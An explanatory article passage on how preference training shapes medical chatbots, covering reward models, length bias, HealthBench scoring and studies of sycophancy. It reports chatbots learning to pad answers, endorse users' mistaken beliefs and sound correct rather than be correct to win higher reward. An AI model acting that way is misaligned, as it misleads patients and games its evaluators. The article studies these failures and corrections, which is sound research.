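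2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
3. The chatbot answered about 31,000 more prompts and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm then adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

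The third step doesn't require anyone to read the answers, so any bias the reward model has learned from the rankings will pass to the chatbot unless researchers notice it and collect new comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also pointed out that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

OpenAI (2022) used the same methods for ChatGPT, with trainers ranking alternative replies within a conversation. In its announcement, OpenAI listed several weaknesses relevant to the forum comparison. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. The reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", so nothing in that step checked whether an answer was correct.

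This training does not invalidate the chatbot's win, because answers that please one group of readers may please another by being better. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. But a high preference score is less surprising, and weaker evidence of medical skill, when the developer has trained the chatbot to get high preference scores.

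### The reward gap behind 78.6%

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing. Turned round, the formula says that the log-odds of being preferred equal the difference in reward:

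ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = reward of A − reward of B

In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's replies received 78.6% of the votes (P = 0.786), which implies a gap of ln(0.786 ÷ 0.214), or about 1.30, between them and the physicians' replies. The published confidence interval corresponds to gaps from 1.10 to 1.50. Against the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, ChatGPT's replies received 62.0% of the votes, which implies a gap of ln(0.620 ÷ 0.380), or about 0.49, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81.

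These figures assume that every pair in a group has the same gap. A real reward model would score each reply separately, and training it to do that well would take far more than 585 votes.

Training can also exaggerate a preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the formula for an idealised version of the third step. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot starts out writing in ChatGPT's style half the time and in the forum physicians' style the other half, and the reward gap between them is 1.30. After training, it uses the ChatGPT style 78.6% of the time if β is 1 and 93% of the time if β is 2, although the graders' preference is the same in both cases.

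### What a reward model would make of length

Suppose, for illustration, that each extra word added 0.005 to a reply's reward. ChatGPT's replies averaged 159 words more than the physicians', so length would account for about 0.80 of the 1.30 gap in reward, and everything else about the replies would account for the other 0.50. A reward model that had learned this would predict a 62% chance that a grader would prefer a reply with 100 words of repetition added to the same reply without them, so a chatbot trained on that reward would learn to pad its replies.

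The drop from 1.30 to 0.49 looks like evidence for something like this, but the longer physician replies may also have had better content, and most were still shorter than ChatGPT's.

Training a reward model on the votes would leave the same ambiguity. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons, however large. Collecting more votes on short physician replies and long chatbot replies would make the estimate of 1.30 more precise without showing what produced it.

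### Evidence on length, agreement and warmth

Early experiments found that much of the gain in reward from training came from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small models on three sets of preferences and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on one set, which had long answers to general questions, while 27% and 53% remained on the other two. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On the first set, the resulting model beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the real reward model. The judges were AI models standing in for people, and they may have favoured long answers themselves.

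Reward models no longer all favour long answers, because developers have tried to correct that preference and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow from about 170 words to nearly 480 and stay correct. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalised length and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

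Two other biases look worse for medicine. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an admission of uncertainty, and adding such an admission to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model could get right on its own, the models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

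Shapira and colleagues found the same tendency with a different test. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the user became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Patients who are convinced of a wrong diagnosis also ask questions that contain a mistake.

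Training chatbots to sound warmer may make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies, had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly while keeping the content, and trained five language models on the result. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average and 8.6 on questions from medical exams. When the user expressed sadness, the average gap was 11.9 points. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself probably did not cause the extra mistakes. The warm models also wrote slightly shorter answers, and shorter answers tended to contain more mistakes, but the average gap was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

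Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to imitate warm examples, though, not on human preferences. They suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness, which would produce the same trade-off in preference training, but they did not test this. The models also date from 2024, and warm versions of current models might lose less accuracy.

### Correcting the reward

The simplest correction is to subtract a small penalty from the reward for every word in the answer. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a small Llama model, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. But the model also became more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had caused no such loss. The likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a model penalized for length drops the hedges first, and reward models already score confident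 answers higher.

The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and the length of its answers would have called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found that none had reported enough to rule out this kind of side effect. They recommend training a chatbot on the corrected reward, then measuring the length of its answers, its confidence, its agreement with users and its accuracy.

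Fein and colleagues had more success by editing the reward model's internal activity. They compared this activity on long and short versions of the same answers and removed the direction in which it differed. When the edited reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. A similar edit reduced the penalty for admitting uncertainty. Editing out the preference for agreement did not work, because the reward models then also gave lower scores for agreeing with users who were right.

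Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that endorse a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making agreement more common. They have not tested this on a trained model. The method would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer endorses a belief only through what it emphasizes.

### Bedside manner and medical facts

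Whether grader preference is a good target depends on what the grader is judging. If a frightened person reads a reply and feels that the writer listened, the reply has achieved most of what bedside manner is for, and no outside standard could show that the feeling was wrong. On this view, the chatbot's lead in empathy was a real achievement, and it is reasonable to train chatbots on such judgments.

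Medical facts are different because a reader can be satisfied with a wrong answer. The reply about the swallowed toothpick scored 4.67 out of 5 for quality even though it wrongly treated a lack of symptoms as proof that the danger had passed. A chatbot trained on that score would have received a high reward for the whole reply, including the error. Preference here is a proxy for correctness, and a chatbot can often raise it more easily by sounding correct than by being correct.

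Grader preference can help with factual accuracy, because graders who know the subject catch mistakes and their votes bring that knowledge into the reward. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. When asked to work only from a supplied text, it invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may have come from the contractors' written examples rather than their rankings, but training on human feedback clearly did not have to make the model less truthful. Preference becomes a less reliable guide to accuracy when graders can't recognize mistakes or don't check for them.

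Grader preference isn't an entirely safe target for bedside manner either. Patients are the natural judges of whether a reply was kind, but Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than outsiders do, because they share any mistake in the question. If they are right, patients are poor judges of whether a reply should have contradicted them. Kindness in medicine also sometimes means saying unwelcome things, and the value of this may not be apparent for weeks. It is better to let patients judge tone, have someone else check the facts, and keep the two scores separate.

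### Separate questions for physicians

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2. Physicians compared the model's answers with other physicians' answers to 1,066 consumer health questions. Rather than choosing the better answer overall, they judged each pair on nine narrower questions, such as which answer better reflected medical consensus, which left out more important information and which was more likely to cause harm. They could also declare a tie.

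The graders favoured Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine questions. On medical consensus, for example, they chose its answer 72.9% of the time. The physicians' answers did better on the question about inaccurate or irrelevant content, a result that a single overall vote would have hidden.

The human answers were probably a fairer comparison than the forum replies, because the physicians who wrote them had no time limit, could look things up and knew they were writing for laypeople. Their answers were still shorter than Med-PaLM 2's, with a median of 337.5 characters against 794 on a smaller set of 140 questions. The researchers acknowledged, citing Ayers and colleagues, that the difference in length might have helped their model. Longer answers would tend to leave out less and include more irrelevant material, which is the pattern the physician graders reported.

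### HealthBench

For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, physicians decided in advance what a good answer should contain. The benchmark has 5,000 realistic health conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. The conversations have about 48,000 criteria in total, sorted into accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and following instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which criteria each answer meets.

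Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total points for all positive criteria, with negative scores counted as zero.

Suppose, for example, that physicians scored replies to the toothpick question by giving 8 points for listing warning signs, 7 for recommending a prompt medical assessment and 5 for responding to the person's fear, and by subtracting 9 for saying that a lack of symptoms means the toothpick has passed. ChatGPT's reply would earn the 8 and the 5, miss the 7 and lose the 9, for 4 points out of a possible 20, or 0.20. Without the sentence that lost 9 points, it would have scored 0.65.

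The criteria still add up to a total, so an answer that contains something dangerous can score well if it has enough good points. The rubric that Cornelisse and colleagues tried on r/AskDocs rates accuracy, safety and empathy separately, so a high rating for one does not hide a low rating for another.

OpenAI checked the automated grading by comparing GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' and found that they agreed about as often as physicians agreed with one another. This supports using GPT-4.1 in place of a physician grader, but it doesn't show that either grades correctly. Physicians can also disagree a great deal, as the New York judges did over replies to patient messages. Written criteria leave less room for disagreement, but someone has to choose the criteria and their weights.

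OpenAI reported that its GPT-4.1 and o3 models outscored physicians' answers on HealthBench. However, the 2025 survey reported that the scores of models of that time fell by about a third when judged on their worst answers instead of their average ones, and that the models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

HealthBench is exposed to long answers too. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and an irrelevant paragraph costs nothing unless a criterion penalises it. OpenAI therefore adjusted for length in a later version, HealthBench Professional. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

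adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

An answer of 2,000 characters, roughly 330 words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, so every extra 1,000 characters costs about 3 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the report uses a larger c, and the same 1,000 characters cost almost 8 points. These are its adjusted scores for three models answering without extended reasoning:

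| | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

The length adjustment moves GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of KMed-31B on the Hard set. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. The formula implies that KMed-31B scored about 42 before the adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39. With the smaller c, GPT-5.6 Sol would have led by about 4 points instead of 16, and the medical content of the answers doesn't determine which value of c is correct.

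Researchers disagree about how much of graders' preference for longer answers is bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that AI judges of medical answers ranked an answer twice as long 1.31 places higher on one set of questions, even after allowing for which model wrote it, but the longer answers may have been better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question also scored higher, yet one family of models wrote more than twice as much as another and got almost the same average, 0.868 and 0.875 out of 1. With fixed criteria, the judges seemed to be rewarding what an answer covered, with length linked to higher scores only because fuller answers tend to be longer.

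Criteria can replace preferences in training as well as in testing. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a health model was rewarded for meeting criteria, and the average length of its answers fell from 683 tokens to 364. The researchers cautioned that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts.

Developers also adapt to what a benchmark measures. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that combines several AI agents. On HealthBench Professional, its answers scored worst when they were under 2,000 characters, because they left out points the criteria required. Above 5,000 characters, the length penalty outweighed the gain from covering more points. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. That length may suit readers too, but the developers based the target on scoring data, not on input from patients.
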